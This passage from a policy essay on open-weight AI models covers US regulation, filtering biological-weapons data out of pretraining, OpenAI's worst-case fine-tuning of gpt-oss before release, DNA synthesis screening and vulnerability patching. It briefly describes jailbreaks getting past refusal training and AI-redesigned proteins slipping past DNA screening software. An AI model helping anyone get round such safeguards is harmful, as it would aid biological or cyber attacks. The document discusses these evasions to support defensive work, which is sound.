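American policy mostly leaves open models alone. The August framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A day after Axios reported this, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that a voluntary review would not reach the leading Chinese developers anyway. The administration had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule might make businesses more careful, but it would not affect a criminal who downloads the weights.

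There are good reasons not to restrict open models broadly. Researchers were able to discover the refusal direction and measure shallow alignment because open models let them inspect activations and probabilities. Open models also let hospitals and law firms keep confidential data on their own computers, and they give customers an alternative to a few large companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

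Developers can make an open model less dangerous before they publish it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed poor at the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and their general abilities barely suffered. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering gives more lasting protection than refusal training because it leaves less knowledge for a jailbreak to reach. It works better for rare facts than for hacking, which depends on the same programming skill that customers want.

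A developer can also attack its own model before releasing it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. That version was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than existing open models, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable for a single release, but over many releases it can permit a large total increase in danger, because each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last. Regulators could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, but they would have to persuade developers in other countries to accept it.

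### Protections outside the model

Measures outside the model work whether the attacker used Claude, a copy of Claude or a textbook. In biology, the best known is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA compare each ordered sequence with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything dangerous. An attacker with perfect instructions for making a virus may still need to get past this screening to obtain the DNA.

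DNA screening has weaknesses like those of a chatbot's safeguards. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or split an order among several, so common standards matter here too. An attacker can also use AI to disguise an order. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed the corresponding DNA. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The researchers tested this on a computer and made none of the proteins. DNA screening also does nothing about explosives or most chemical weapons, so governments have to rely on controlling the ingredients for those.

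In computer security, the equivalent is to fix flaws before attackers can use them. The June order told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order also calls for giving organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities wider access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

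Patching could make a temporary lead in AI useful to defenders. Suppose vetted users of model A find a flaw in the first month, the software's maker fixes it in the second, and 95% of its customers have installed the patch by the fifth. When the open-weight copy appears in the sixth month, attackers can use it to exploit that flaw against only one customer in 20. If installation takes a year, most customers are still exposed at that point. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, so publishing fixes faster than people can install them may increase the danger for those who wait. Rural hospitals and small utilities may need staff and money to install patches as much as they need a better model to find flaws.
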